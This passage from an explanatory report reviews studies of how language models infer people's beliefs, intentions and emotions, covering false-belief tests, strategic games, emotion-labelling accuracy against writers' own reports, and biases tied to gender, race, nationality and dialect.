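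Rivière and colleagues also asked about Marta, who always knows where the wine is because she moved it. When the sentence said that Marta "thinks", Olmo 2 13B still favoured the garage, and more strongly if David had a false belief, although his belief has no bearing on hers. The model seems to have attributed David's ignorance to Marta. It kept track of many of the facts without connecting them to what each character could know. It could usually identify where the object was at the start and end of a story and who had moved it, but not who had put it in its original place.

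### Whether predictions and explanations match

A model that understood people through a single account of how minds produce behaviour could use that account in both directions. It could predict what John will do from what he believes and wants, and infer what he believes or wants from what he does. In *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o's answers in the two directions were consistent with each other, without requiring the model to reason as a person would.

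In their main scenario, John stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about fifty steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The researchers varied the contents, John's beliefs about them and his tastes, which gave 243 combinations, and had GPT-4o predict which container he would choose in each. Bayes' rule then gives the inferences that would follow from these predictions. For a desire D, given John's belief B, the actual contents S and his action A, it is:

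P(D | B, S, A) ∝ P(A | B, D, S) × the prior probability of D

Suppose John believes that the box holds apples and the basket holds oranges. A model gives a probability of 0.05 that he will walk to the basket if he likes only apples, 0.90 if he likes only oranges, and 0.20 if he likes both. John walks to the basket. If the three preferences were equally likely beforehand, the probability that he likes only oranges is now 0.90/(0.05 + 0.90 + 0.20), or about 78%. If the model then concludes that John probably likes apples, its conclusion is inconsistent with its own predictions.

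GPT-4o's direct inferences did not correlate positively with the calculated ones. In a logically equivalent scenario about choosing between two film screenings, the correlation was 0.57 for desires but only 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for both together. GPT-4o did better on a looser check, which tested only whether the inferred state would lead to the observed action. It passed in 81% to 89% of cases in the film scenario, but many states pass this check because there are only two possible actions.

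Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social skills do not come from a theory of mind. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one model and two artificial scenarios, and a correlation of 0.57 is moderate, which is hard to reconcile with "no coherence" in the title. The result does show that accuracy in one direction doesn't guarantee accuracy in the other. False-belief stories give the model the circumstances and ask what a character believes or will do, whereas an assistant reading a user's complaint sees the behaviour and must infer what is behind it.

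### Characters in novels

Literary text is closer to that situation, because readers must infer much of what characters feel and want from their behaviour. In *EvolvTrip*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a test called LitCharToM from 20 classic books. It has 2,539 multiple-choice questions about what characters believe, desire, feel and intend, each with four options, so guessing gives 25%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models when they were given the current part of the plot.

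| Model | Belief | Desire | Emotion | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.4 | 70.5 | 72.3 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.4 | 70.9 | 72.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.9 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9 | 56.6 | 59.6 | 58.5 |

Models do slightly better on questions about emotions than on questions about beliefs, which is surprising, but the gap is only about four points. With roughly 635 questions of each type, chance could produce a gap that size for any one model. The agreement between models is weak evidence that the gap is real, because they all answered the same questions. Some emotion questions may also be easier because the text nearly states the answer. GPT-4o wrote the questions and correct answers from dialogues that include the characters' private thoughts, which often name an emotion outright.

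Human annotators checked the questions, but the answer key is still largely GPT-4o's interpretation. If GPT-4o interprets characters too charitably, a model with the same bias will score well unless the annotators caught the error. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may favour certain interpretations when it describes characters, and that conflicted or unconscious feelings do not fit their format.

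That format is called EvolvTrip. It records each of a character's mental states as a short statement with a subject, a relation and an object, labelled with the part of the plot it belongs to. For the birthday dinner, one statement might be "Owen, feels towards, annoyed with Nadia". When the researchers added such statements to the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's average rose from 70.7% to 74.4% and Qwen3-14B's from 58.0% to 63.5%. They take this as evidence that models benefit from an explicit record of mental states. They may be right, but GPT-4o, which could see the characters' thoughts, also produced the record, so some of the gain could come from hints about the answers.

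Giving models more of the story did not reliably help. Adding summaries of earlier parts of the plot lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 57.4% to 52.8% but raised GPT-4o's by a point and a half. Smaller models may have had trouble finding the relevant details in a longer text.

LitCharToM leaves out beliefs about other people's beliefs, so it doesn't test nesting. None of the studies described here gave a model the 84 vignettes that Whalen and colleagues wrote for human readers, or asked one to rate a sentence's level of nesting, as their literature students did. Both would be easy to try. The ratings would show whether models report mental states in a recipe or miss them in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and whether they consistently rate sentences higher or lower than the students did.

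### GPT-5 against opponents that think ahead

The strongest evidence that models can reason about other minds comes from games, where a player has to act on a prediction. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), people and models played repeated rounds against computer opponents that varied in sophistication.

One game was rock-paper-scissors, with the moves renamed to three neutral letters for the models. A level 0 opponent did not reason about the player. A level 1 opponent predicted the player's next move, and a level 2 opponent assumed that the player was predicting too. If a level 2 opponent has been playing a lot of rock, it expects the player to respond with paper, so it switches to scissors. A player who sees this coming plays rock and wins. Paper, the obvious reply to rock, would lose. To win consistently, a player must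 therefore reason exactly one level deeper than the opponent.

GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three opponents. As the opponents became more sophisticated, people's scores fell slightly while GPT-5's rose. Sohail and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each player's choices to estimate how sophisticated an opponent the player seemed to expect. By this estimate, GPT-5 adjusted correctly to all three opponents. People adjusted clearly to the simplest, partly to the next and not to the most sophisticated. DeepSeek's model also failed to adjust to the most sophisticated opponent, and its scores fell steeply as the opponents became more sophisticated.

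In the other game, the player was an employee who could work or shirk while an employer decided whether to inspect. Here GPT-5 only matched people, earning an average of 0.53 per round to their 0.55. GPT-4.1 earned 0.37 and worked in fewer than one round in twenty, but it earned 0.56 when the researchers had it predict the employer's choice before each move. This suggests that GPT-4.1 could reason about the opponent but mostly didn't unless prompted. Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more with this prompt, even though its predictions were less accurate than random guesses, so higher earnings don't necessarily mean that a model is better at predicting its opponent.

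The comparison favoured the models in one respect, because they saw a list of the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them and had three or four seconds to choose. The link between adjusting to the opponent and winning was also weak, and not statistically significant for any group. Still, a bias like the one with "thinks" is unlikely to explain GPT-5's results, because a fixed habit would not have suited all three opponents. GPT-5 is also much more capable than the models in the false-belief studies. Any conclusion from Olmo 2 that language models in general can't track what others expect has to account for GPT-5's results.

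### Why following beliefs is not enough

The table's answers to the four questions about David at the window depend only on who saw what, so a model could get every belief right and still misjudge the characters' feelings and motives. David might have been grateful when he saw Marta moving the wine, irritated that she had overruled him, or amused. If the story hadn't mentioned that Marta wanted the wine cold, she could have been hiding it from David or from a guest who drinks too much.

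Games have a similar limitation. The rules fix what each player wants, and every round shows whether the last prediction was right. When someone asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel, no rules fix what the other person wants, and often nothing shows whether the model was right about them.

The test scores can't fill this gap. Street and colleagues did not control whether their statements were about thinking, knowing or feeling, so their results include no separate score for emotions. Jones and colleagues note that people who do well on one such test don't reliably do well on others, or function well socially and emotionally. There is even less reason to expect such consistency from a model, which may have learned each skill from different kinds of text.

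Like Austen's Emma, a model can reason through several levels of mental states from a wrong starting point. Suppose Nadia's late arrival hurt Owen rather than annoyed him, and he meant his remark about the soup to show it. A model that concludes "Owen wanted Nadia to realise that he was annoyed" has found all three levels and assigned them to the right people, but it has mistaken his hurt for annoyance. It might then advise Nadia to give him time to calm down, when he wanted her to say she was sorry to have missed the evening.

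## Which emotions do models get wrong, measured against what the writer reports?

To find out which emotions models misread, researchers ask people to label the emotions in their own writing. They then have other people and models label the same texts, and compare those labels with the writers' own.

Li and colleagues recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who uploaded screenshots of 729 of their own posts. For each post, the user ticked every emotion they thought it expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people labelled the same post. Three, the in-group, shared the user's age group, gender and race, while the other three, the out-group, differed on at least two of these. Five models also labelled the screenshots: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Within each group, the researchers kept the labels that a majority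 had chosen.

Three measures compare these labels with the author's. Suppose an author reports joy and pride, and a model answers joy, excitement and love. *Precision* is the share of the model's labels that the author also chose, here one in three. *Recall* is the share of the author's labels that the model also chose, here one in two. *F1*, the F-score from the sarcasm studies, is 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.40. The real models did about as well as the one in this example.

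| Labels from | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| In-group readers | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Out-group readers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

When models named an emotion, they were right about as often as the in-group readers, and they missed fewer of the emotions that authors reported. But in-group readers matched or beat the models on grief, sadness and curiosity. Everyone did badly on relief, realization and neutral. Nobody did well overall. On average, the models missed half of the emotions that authors reported, and more than six in ten of the models' labels did not match the author's.

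### Extra labels and missing labels

Precision divides the correct labels by the labels given, and recall divides them by the labels reported. If we divide recall by precision, the correct labels cancel out:

recall ÷ precision = labels given ÷ labels reported

Models assign about 1.3 emotion labels for each one the writer reported (0.50/0.38), compared with about 0.8 for in-group readers and 0.7 for out-group readers. Models therefore seem to add emotions, while human readers seem to miss some.

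The calculation is approximate because the scores in the table are *macro-averages*, which count a rare emotion as much as a common one. Suppose writers report joy 100 times and grief 10 times. A model predicts joy 100 times, 60 of them correctly, and grief 40 times, 8 of them correctly. Its average precision is 0.4 and its average recall is 0.7. Dividing recall by precision gives 1.75 predicted labels per reported label, but the true figure is 140/110, or 1.27.

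Other results from the same study support the direction of the finding, if not its exact size. The models' label counts exceeded the authors' more often than the readers' counts did. Authors called 6.3% of their posts neutral (about 46 posts), compared with 4.1% for in-group readers and 0.1% for the models (one post).

The study's confusion matrices, which show which emotions the models mix up, help identify the extra labels. Most mix-ups are between two positive emotions or two negative ones. When Li and colleagues merged the 28 categories into seven broad groups, the models' recall was 0.61 and their precision 0.57, so the ratio of recall to precision fell to about 1.07. Much of the surplus must therefore consist of near-synonyms, such as excitement added to joy, which is a mild mistake. But the models' F1 was still only 0.54 with seven groups, so they also chose emotions quite unlike the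 ones writers reported.

The readers' shortage of labels is less certain, because majority voting causes some of it. If three readers each see two emotions in a post but agree on only one, the vote keeps that label and discards the other three. Scored individually, in-group readers had an average recall of 0.39 and a precision of 0.32. These averages are per post rather than per emotion, so their ratio isn't comparable with the ones above, but they don't suggest that a single reader misses more emotions than they wrongly add. Voting removes fewer of the models' labels because the models agree with one another more. The models also had to answer yes or no for each of the 28 categories, which may have led them to pick more emotions than they would have from a list.

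### Newer models lean in both directions

A later test suggests that models don't always add emotions. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 accounts of recent events from people in the UK and the US, about 95 words each. GPT-4o interviewed the writers and assembled the accounts from their answers, largely in their own words. The writers then chose from ten positive and ten negative groups of emotion words, such as "angry, frustrated, annoyed". Five outside readers labelled each of 500 accounts, and the researchers scored each reader individually. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

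Sun and colleagues report precision and recall for each emotion, so the ratio no longer depends on averaging across emotions. The table, calculated from their figures, shows how many times a model or reader chose an emotion for each time a writer reported it.

| Emotion | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Outside readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Love | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Calm | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
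| Worry | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Sadness | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Anger | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Shame | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Inspiration | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Amusement | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Disgust | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified anger, the writer agreed 89% of the time, but it missed 44% of the writers who had reported anger. It attributed sympathy too often, and writers agreed with that label only 21% of the time.

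The outside readers were often less accurate than the models, but most of their ratios are close to 1. They saw disgust where the writer felt none about as often as they missed it, so their errors largely cancel out in a count. The models' errors don't cancel out, so anyone who used GPT-5.2 to estimate how many of these writers felt disgust would get about a fifth of the true number. Reader A and Reader B in the earlier example differ in the same way.

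Several things could explain why the models of 2024 added labels and these mostly didn't. These models are newer. The emotion groups are broad, so they combine near-synonyms. The interview also included a question about how the event had left the writer feeling, so many accounts state an emotion outright, which a social media post may not do. Because the two studies differ in all these ways, comparing them can't show which differences matter.

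Models are unlikely to have a general bias towards pleasant emotions, although the table might suggest that they prefer gentle emotions to hostile ones. They also underuse inspiration and amusement, and some overuse disapproval on other material. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B labelled 2,000 Reddit comments. All three chose disapproval more often than human readers did, by 16 to 27 percentage points, and chose neutral less often. Qwen3-8B overused neutral instead. The models were compared with readers of the comments, so the result doesn't show that they misjudged the commenters.

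### Guilt, shame and sadness

*Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* shows most clearly which emotions models mistake for one another. It uses ISEAR, a 1990s collection in which students around the world described times they had felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame and guilt. The researchers selected 5,250 events, 50 for each emotion from each of 15 countries, all in English translation. Six models then picked one of the seven emotions for each event, playing a person from each of the 15 countries in turn.

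The models' average accuracy ranged from 63% to about 75%. They almost always identified joy correctly, and fear was the next most accurate. For the other five emotions, the table again shows how many times a model answered with each emotion for every event where the writer reported it, calculated from the study's precision and recall. Every emotion occurs equally often in the data, so an unbiased model would score 1.0 for each.

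| Emotion | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Shame | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Guilt | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Anger | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Disgust | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Four of the six models heavily overused sadness, mostly in place of anger, disgust and shame. One student described being insulted in front of their parents, who believed the insults. The student reported anger, but GPT-4o answered sadness or shame for all five nationalities the paper lists for this event. Mistral 7B chose sadness so often that it found 95% of the sad events, but only 39% of its "sadness" answers were correct. Sadness may be a safe guess because almost any unpleasant event could make somebody sad.

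The models mistook guilt for shame and shame for guilt, but most favoured one of the two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned towards shame, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 towards guilt. Combining the models' answers might therefore cancel some of the error, but it would not help with disgust, which all six models underused.

Models confuse emotions that resemble each other. According to *appraisal theory*, which Sun and colleagues use, an emotion depends on how a person evaluates an event, including how much it matters, who is responsible and whether the person could control it. The facts alone often fit several evaluations. A student who failed an exam through laziness may feel guilty about not working or ashamed of what others will think. The student in the data reported shame, but GPT-4o mostly answered guilt. Disgust at someone's conduct also sounds much like anger. Sun and colleagues found that models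 judged how much an event mattered to the writer fairly well, but had the most trouble with responsibility, control and certainty. Those judgements help distinguish one negative emotion from another, so errors in them may contribute to the confusions, but the researchers did not show that they do.

Some of the models' errors on ISEAR are debatable. One student, asked about guilt, described kicking a classroom chair "to express my anger", and GPT-4o answered anger. The student presumably felt both, but the format allowed only one answer. This restriction could also partly explain why models chose sadness too often. In Sun and colleagues' test, where models could choose several emotions, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose sadness about as often as the writers did.

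Models underused disgust in both studies, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet overused shame in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.6 underused it in the other. The tests differ too much to attribute this reversal to the change of model. Still, a correction developed for one model and format could increase errors in another.

The writer's country affected accuracy more than the nationality a model was told to play. GPT-4o correctly identified the emotion in 80% of the events from Austria and Malawi but 62% of those from China, while its average accuracy varied by three points across the 15 roles. When a Chinese student reported disgust at girls "dressed up like Americans", GPT-4o answered joy in every role listed. ISEAR has long been public, so models may have seen some of its labels in training, which would make the accuracy figures too high.

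### Do models overstate how strongly people feel?

A model can name the right emotion and still misjudge its strength. Sun and colleagues asked their writers to rate how positive and how negative the event had made them feel, each on a seven-point scale. For negative feelings, the typical error (root mean square, as a share of the scale) was 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.25 for GPT-5.2 and 0.32 for outside readers. Both models were also closer than outside readers on positive feelings. Squaring the errors removes their direction, so these figures can't show whether models overstate feelings.

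Overstatement is clearest in what models write. Sun and colleagues had models answer questions about an event as if they were the person who had described it. A man who had watched his basketball team lose said he wasn't in control because he was just watching from home. Claude, answering as him, wrote that he felt "completely powerless and frustrated". A parent whose flight to Disneyland was cancelled wrote that the trip had mattered a lot, and Claude called it "a magical moment stolen from them".

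This exaggerated language may also affect the models' ratings. When Sun and colleagues gave the two models their own answers along with the story, the models' errors on negative intensity grew by about a fifth. The researchers suggest exaggerated wording as one possible reason, but did not test it separately. Models don't always exaggerate, though. When one writer felt only "OK" after the expected death of a friend's 96-year-old mother, Claude and the writer both said the event hadn't really hurt, while the human reader said it had.

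Other studies point in different directions:

- In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o rated how arousing and how pleasant a set of pictures was. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.81 and 0.89. A correlation ignores a constant error, however, and the ratings concern what a picture evokes in people on average.
- *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* had GPT-4-Turbo label anger in German news articles and readers' comments. The researchers compared it with three human coders and called its labels "reliable and conservative", which is the opposite of overstatement.
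- Qwen3-8B kept its ratings near the middle of the scale in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*. They varied about half as much as people's, so it would tend to understate strong feelings and overstate weak ones.
- In *Outraged AI* (2025), models took part in a study of how people enforce fairness. Emotion influenced their decisions more than it did people's, and cost influenced them less. But the models were reporting feelings of their own, so this is at most indirect evidence about how they read others.

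Together, the studies support the claim that models can write about other people's feelings in stronger terms than those people use, but not the broader claim that models overstate intensity in general.

Intensity may also be hard to recover from words at all. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) used recorded monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings straight afterwards, on *valence* (negative to positive) and *activation* (calm to excited). The paper measures agreement with a coefficient that is 1 for identical ratings and about 0 for unrelated ones, and that also penalises constant errors. Working from transcripts, the open model gpt-oss-20B scored 0.34 on valence but only 0.04 on activation. People who rated the recordings did no better on activation, and a model trained on sound also failed. The speakers apparently did not show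 how calm or agitated they were in a way others could detect.

### Feelings that the words don't state

When a text names the emotion, models usually identify it. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* scores 28 emotion categories on how closely each label matches the words people use to express that emotion. The four models tested tended to agree more with human readers on categories with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.51). The correlation between models and readers was 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude, which usually comes with a "thank you", and 0.06 to 0.13 for nervousness.

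Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with writers' own labels. Readers and models did almost perfectly on posts that contained words like "happy". They did badly on a post whose writer introduced a pet dove called Toki and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. They also did badly on posts full of emotional language whose writers reported feeling nothing in particular. Many of the other posts they got wrong were replies from Reddit discussions, which the labellers saw without the surrounding conversation.

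El-Tawil and colleagues also found that gpt-oss-20B agreed more with speakers about valence in monologues it rated as more personally significant to them. On a significance scale from 1 to 5, agreement was about 0.8 at level 5 and close to zero at levels 1 and 2. The researchers conclude that people show their feelings more openly when a subject matters to them. That is plausible, but the most significant monologues may instead describe very good or very bad events, which are easy to tell apart. The researchers point out that significance barely correlates with valence, but this would also be true if the significant events included both extremes. Another limitation is that the same model produced the significance scores and the valence estimates.

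Newer models have improved at matching trained observers. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* compared six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with human annotators of therapy sessions. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the annotators fell below 0.50 for fear, anxiety and depression, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its average over nine emotions was 0.61, while the best of the six models reached 0.74. The annotators were not the clients, so the newer models may be no better at identifying what the clients felt. Among the studies described here, the newest models compared with writers' own labels are GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

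### Irony and politeness

Recognizing irony depends even more on what a reader knows. In *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, people read messages after learning about the events behind them. They saw sarcasm in 82% of cases when the events suggested it and in under 2% when they didn't. A model that receives only the message lacks this context. It will mistake an ironic "thank you so much" for gratitude more often than it mistakes sincere thanks for anger, because both usually look like gratitude.

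Direct evidence on models and irony is weaker. In *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation*, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the verdict of an 18-person panel on perception and intent only 23.8% of the time, while individual annotators agreed with it about 60% of the time. The researchers attribute the gap to context, sarcasm and hidden intent. But they don't score sarcasm separately, and each annotator had helped decide the panel's verdict, which favours the humans. GPT-4 Turbo is also several generations old. A better test would give current models the tweets that Oprea and Magdy collected, with and without a description of the events behind them, and score the answers against the writers' own explanations.

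Politeness may cause a similar problem, because people also say thank you out of habit. In the customer-service chats that Labat and colleagues collected, customers and outside annotators often disagreed about gratitude, joy and relief, perhaps partly because of polite thanks. None of the studies above isolates politeness in models, but there is reason to expect models to take thanks at face value too. Gratitude is one of the emotions on which models and human readers agree most, probably because both rely on the same words. In Sun and colleagues' test, when GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled a writer as grateful, the writer had not reported gratitude about 40% of the time. The rate was the same for outside readers.

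## Do the errors change with who the person is said to be?

In the ISEAR collection, a woman described a serious argument with someone dear to her and reported feeling angry. Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024), in *Angry Men, Sad Women*, gave this event to Llama 2 7B and asked for the main emotion it would feel. Its answer was sadness when told to respond as a woman, but anger when told to respond as a man, with a mention of a "natural instinct" to defend itself. Only the gender in the prompt had changed, and the answer for a woman did not match the emotion the woman had reported.

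Researchers have looked for such differences with three designs, which answer different questions.

| What the model does | Example |
|---|---|
| Judges a person described as a group member | "A woman has had a serious argument with a friend. What does she feel?" |
| Plays a group member | "You are a woman. What would you feel after a serious argument with a friend?" |
| Reads a group member's own writing | A woman's message about the argument, which doesn't mention her gender |

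When a user asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a female colleague, the chatbot judges the colleague from a description. If a test changes only the label, such as "female", a consistent change in the answers must come from the label.

Asking a model to play a member of a group also isolates the label's effect, but it invites stereotypes. In one prompt, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues told the model to stay "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity". The answers show what the model associates with a group, but it may not use those associations when it isn't asked to play a role. In one variant, the model plays someone interpreting another person's feelings. If the role is a woman, this tests how the model portrays women's interpretations of others, not how it interprets women's own feelings.

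Testing models on people's own writing comes closest to everyday use. But two groups' texts may differ in topic as well as style, which makes it harder to tell why a model's errors differ between the groups.

### Personas and the emotions models give them

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, respond to 7,586 events from the ISEAR dataset as a man and as a woman. The models answered "anger" 13,173 times as men and 7,042 times as women, and "sadness" 6,886 times as men and 10,635 times as women. All five models showed this pattern, though it was weakest in Mistral 7B. Llama 2 70B answered "anger" 3,270 times as a man and 645 times as a woman.

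The researchers compared one model's answers, those of Llama 2 13B, with the writers' own labels. The model's precision and recall imply that when it played a man, it chose anger 1.8 times as often as writers reported it, and sadness about as often as they did. When it played a woman, it chose anger only 0.6 times as often as writers reported it, and sadness 2.1 times as often.

In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) tested four small models on the same events with personas of 110 nationalities. The models attributed shame more often to people from the Asia-Pacific region, and fear and joy more often to Africans. For example, Gemma 2 9B attributed anger to an American persona after a big fight with their parents, but sadness to a Zambian persona after the same event.

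For each of 16 countries, the researchers compared the models' answers with what respondents from that country had reported. The models recognised at least 85% of the joyful events in every country and at least 75% of the sad ones. For anger, the share ranged from 33% in Sweden to 66% in Malawi, and for shame from 20% in Australia and the United States to 65% in Malawi. Although the models associated shame with Asia, with a Chinese persona they recognised only 34% of the events that Chinese respondents had labelled as shame.

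These differences between countries don't show that the personas caused the errors, because each country's respondents also described different events. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* varied the writer's country and the persona's country separately, and found that the writer's mattered more. The paper's results for personas with both a nationality and a gender also need checking, because separate measurements would hardly ever be so uniform. Adding "male" raised the accuracy for anger by exactly five percentage points in 15 of the 16 countries, and did the same for disgust.

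### A racial gap that outlasts a change of tone

*Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki, 2026) tested newer models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano. The models reacted to news headlines on six three-point scales, such as happy, neutral or unhappy. Some headlines were false, including one about a retired agent confessing to killing Princess Diana. The researchers presented each headline with and without a note that fact-checkers had confirmed it as true or false.

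Without a persona, the note changed the ratings for false headlines from mostly negative to mostly positive. Positive ratings rose from 15% to 68% and negative ratings fell from 57% to 13%, although Nemotron changed much less than the other models. This reaction is reasonable, since it is a relief to learn that an alarming story is false.

The researchers had the models play 12 people who differed in race, gender and age. Of the 84 statistically significant differences between Black and White personas, 82 were cases where the models gave the Black persona more negative feelings. The gap appeared with and without the note. For confirmed false headlines, it widened on five of the six scales for GPT-5.4 mini and on three for Nemotron. It narrowed or reversed for Claude Haiku 4.5, but almost all of Claude's ratings were then positive, which left little room for a difference. The models also mostly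 gave Asian and female personas more negative feelings, while the effect of age varied by model.

This rules out the explanation that the models make Black personas more negative only because the news is bad. It doesn't show that the models are wrong about Black readers, because the researchers didn't ask any people to react to the headlines.

### Llama as a reader from another group

Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, asked Llama 3.1 405B to identify the emotion in short scenes while taking on different personas. GPT-4o wrote 20 scenes for each of 135 emotion words, without using the word itself. Llama then completed sentences such as "As a Black person, I think the emotion involved in this situation is". An answer counted as correct if it matched the word GPT-4o had written the scene for. Without a persona, Llama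 gave the exact word 15.2% of the time and a word from the correct broad group, out of six, 87.1% of the time.

Llama's mistakes changed with the persona:

- As a Black person, it often took sadness for anger.
- As an Asian person, it labelled many scenes of anger, fear and sadness as shame.
- As a Hindu, it often labelled negative emotions as guilt.
- As a physically disabled person, it answered "frustration" for 26.5% of all scenes.
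- As a woman with a low income, it tended to see fear in other emotions.

Accuracy was lower for female, Black, low-income and less educated personas than for male, White, high-income and highly educated ones. It was lowest for personas that combined several of these traits, such as a low-income Black woman.

Most individual answers stayed the same, however. Llama answered differently as a man than as a woman on 419 of the 2,700 scenes, and differently as an able-bodied person than as a disabled person on 744. Some of the changes were also small. For example, the Asian persona chose "shame" more often and "embarrassment" less often than an American persona did, but the two words are close in meaning.

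To find out whether people make the same mistakes, the researchers had 60 participants read one scene for each of the 135 words and choose from six emotions. Black participants tended to mistake fear for anger, and women tended to mistake anger for fear. Llama showed the same patterns, though more weakly, when answering as a Black person and as a woman. But the women were more accurate than the men overall, whereas Llama was more accurate when answering as a man, so it apparently portrays women as worse than men at reading emotions.

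The human comparison included only 16 Black participants and two Asian ones, so it can't show whether Asian readers see more shame than others do. GPT-4o also determined which answers counted as correct, so a "mistake" may be a reasonable reading that differs from the one GPT-4o chose. Even if Llama imitated each group of readers perfectly, we still wouldn't know how it interprets a message from an Asian user.

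### When the model judges someone else

The gender difference almost disappears when models judge a described person. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025), Herbert, Sun and colleagues gave six models 1,000 descriptions of people in photographs, each in a male and a female version, and asked them to pick the person's emotions from a list of 26. GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek's chat model and TinyLlama showed no significant difference for any emotion, and no model showed one for anger or sadness.

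Only 4 of Herbert and colleagues' 155 tests were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about eight. These figures don't support their conclusion that most of the models are biased on at least one emotion. The tests compared totals, so changes in opposite directions on individual descriptions could have cancelled out. But a large, consistent tendency to attribute anger to men and sadness to women would have shown up.

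The role-play instruction may explain why personas produced such large differences and descriptions didn't. But the studies also used different models and material, and a description of a visible scene may leave less to guess than the words "a serious argument". Testing the same models on the same events in both designs would settle whether the instruction is responsible.

Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, also had models judge described people, but asked for causes instead of emotions. In one of their examples, Wei, who is Chinese, wins a national maths competition. The model chooses between effort, ability, an easy task and good luck. Effort and ability credit something in Wei, and the other two credit the circumstances, which is the distinction Heider drew. From the model's probabilities, the researchers calculate:

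d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck)

If a model assigns 0.40 to effort, 0.30 to ability, 0.20 to an easy task and 0.10 to luck, then d is 0.40. A positive d means the person gets credit for a success and blame for a failure.

The researchers ran about 140,000 prompts on three models, varying gender, nationality, race and religion. Their results only partly support their conclusion that marginalised groups receive less credit for success and more blame for failure. The models gave Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women more personal credit or blame than men from the same groups. They attributed the outcomes of both White and Black men mostly to circumstances. They often blamed German, French, Japanese and Korean people personally for their failures. When a second person had also succeeded, Qwen 32B gave East Asians less credit, but the other two models did not.

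The explanations also depended heavily on the model. Aya Expanse 8B favoured difficulty and luck, while the two larger models favoured effort. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that none of these answers can be called correct, because the prompts don't say why Wei won. But the answers can still show inconsistency. If a model blames one colleague's lateness on character and another's on traffic when only the name and nationality differ, nothing in the story justifies the difference.

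### Anger read into a dialect

A model can treat groups differently without being told who belongs to them, because the way people write can reveal their group. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) studied African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar, in which "I be out every Friday" describes a habit. They collected labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which had many features of the dialect. Only African American annotators who speak AAVE decided which emotions those tweets expressed.

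GPT-4o mini wrongly labeled tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) as angry 2.8 times as often as other tweets, and wrongly labeled them as showing disgust 2.9 times as often. It missed joy in them four times as often. Among tweets that contained no anger, SpanEmo, an older program popular with researchers, labeled 60% of the AAVE tweets as angry, compared with 25% of the others.

A real difference in how often people are angry can't explain this result, because these rates count only tweets in which the annotators found no anger. The annotators probably didn't cause it by under-reporting anger either, since they generally saw more anger than annotators from outside the group. But they saw less disgust in AAVE tweets than outsiders did, so the figure for disgust depends more on whose judgement we trust.

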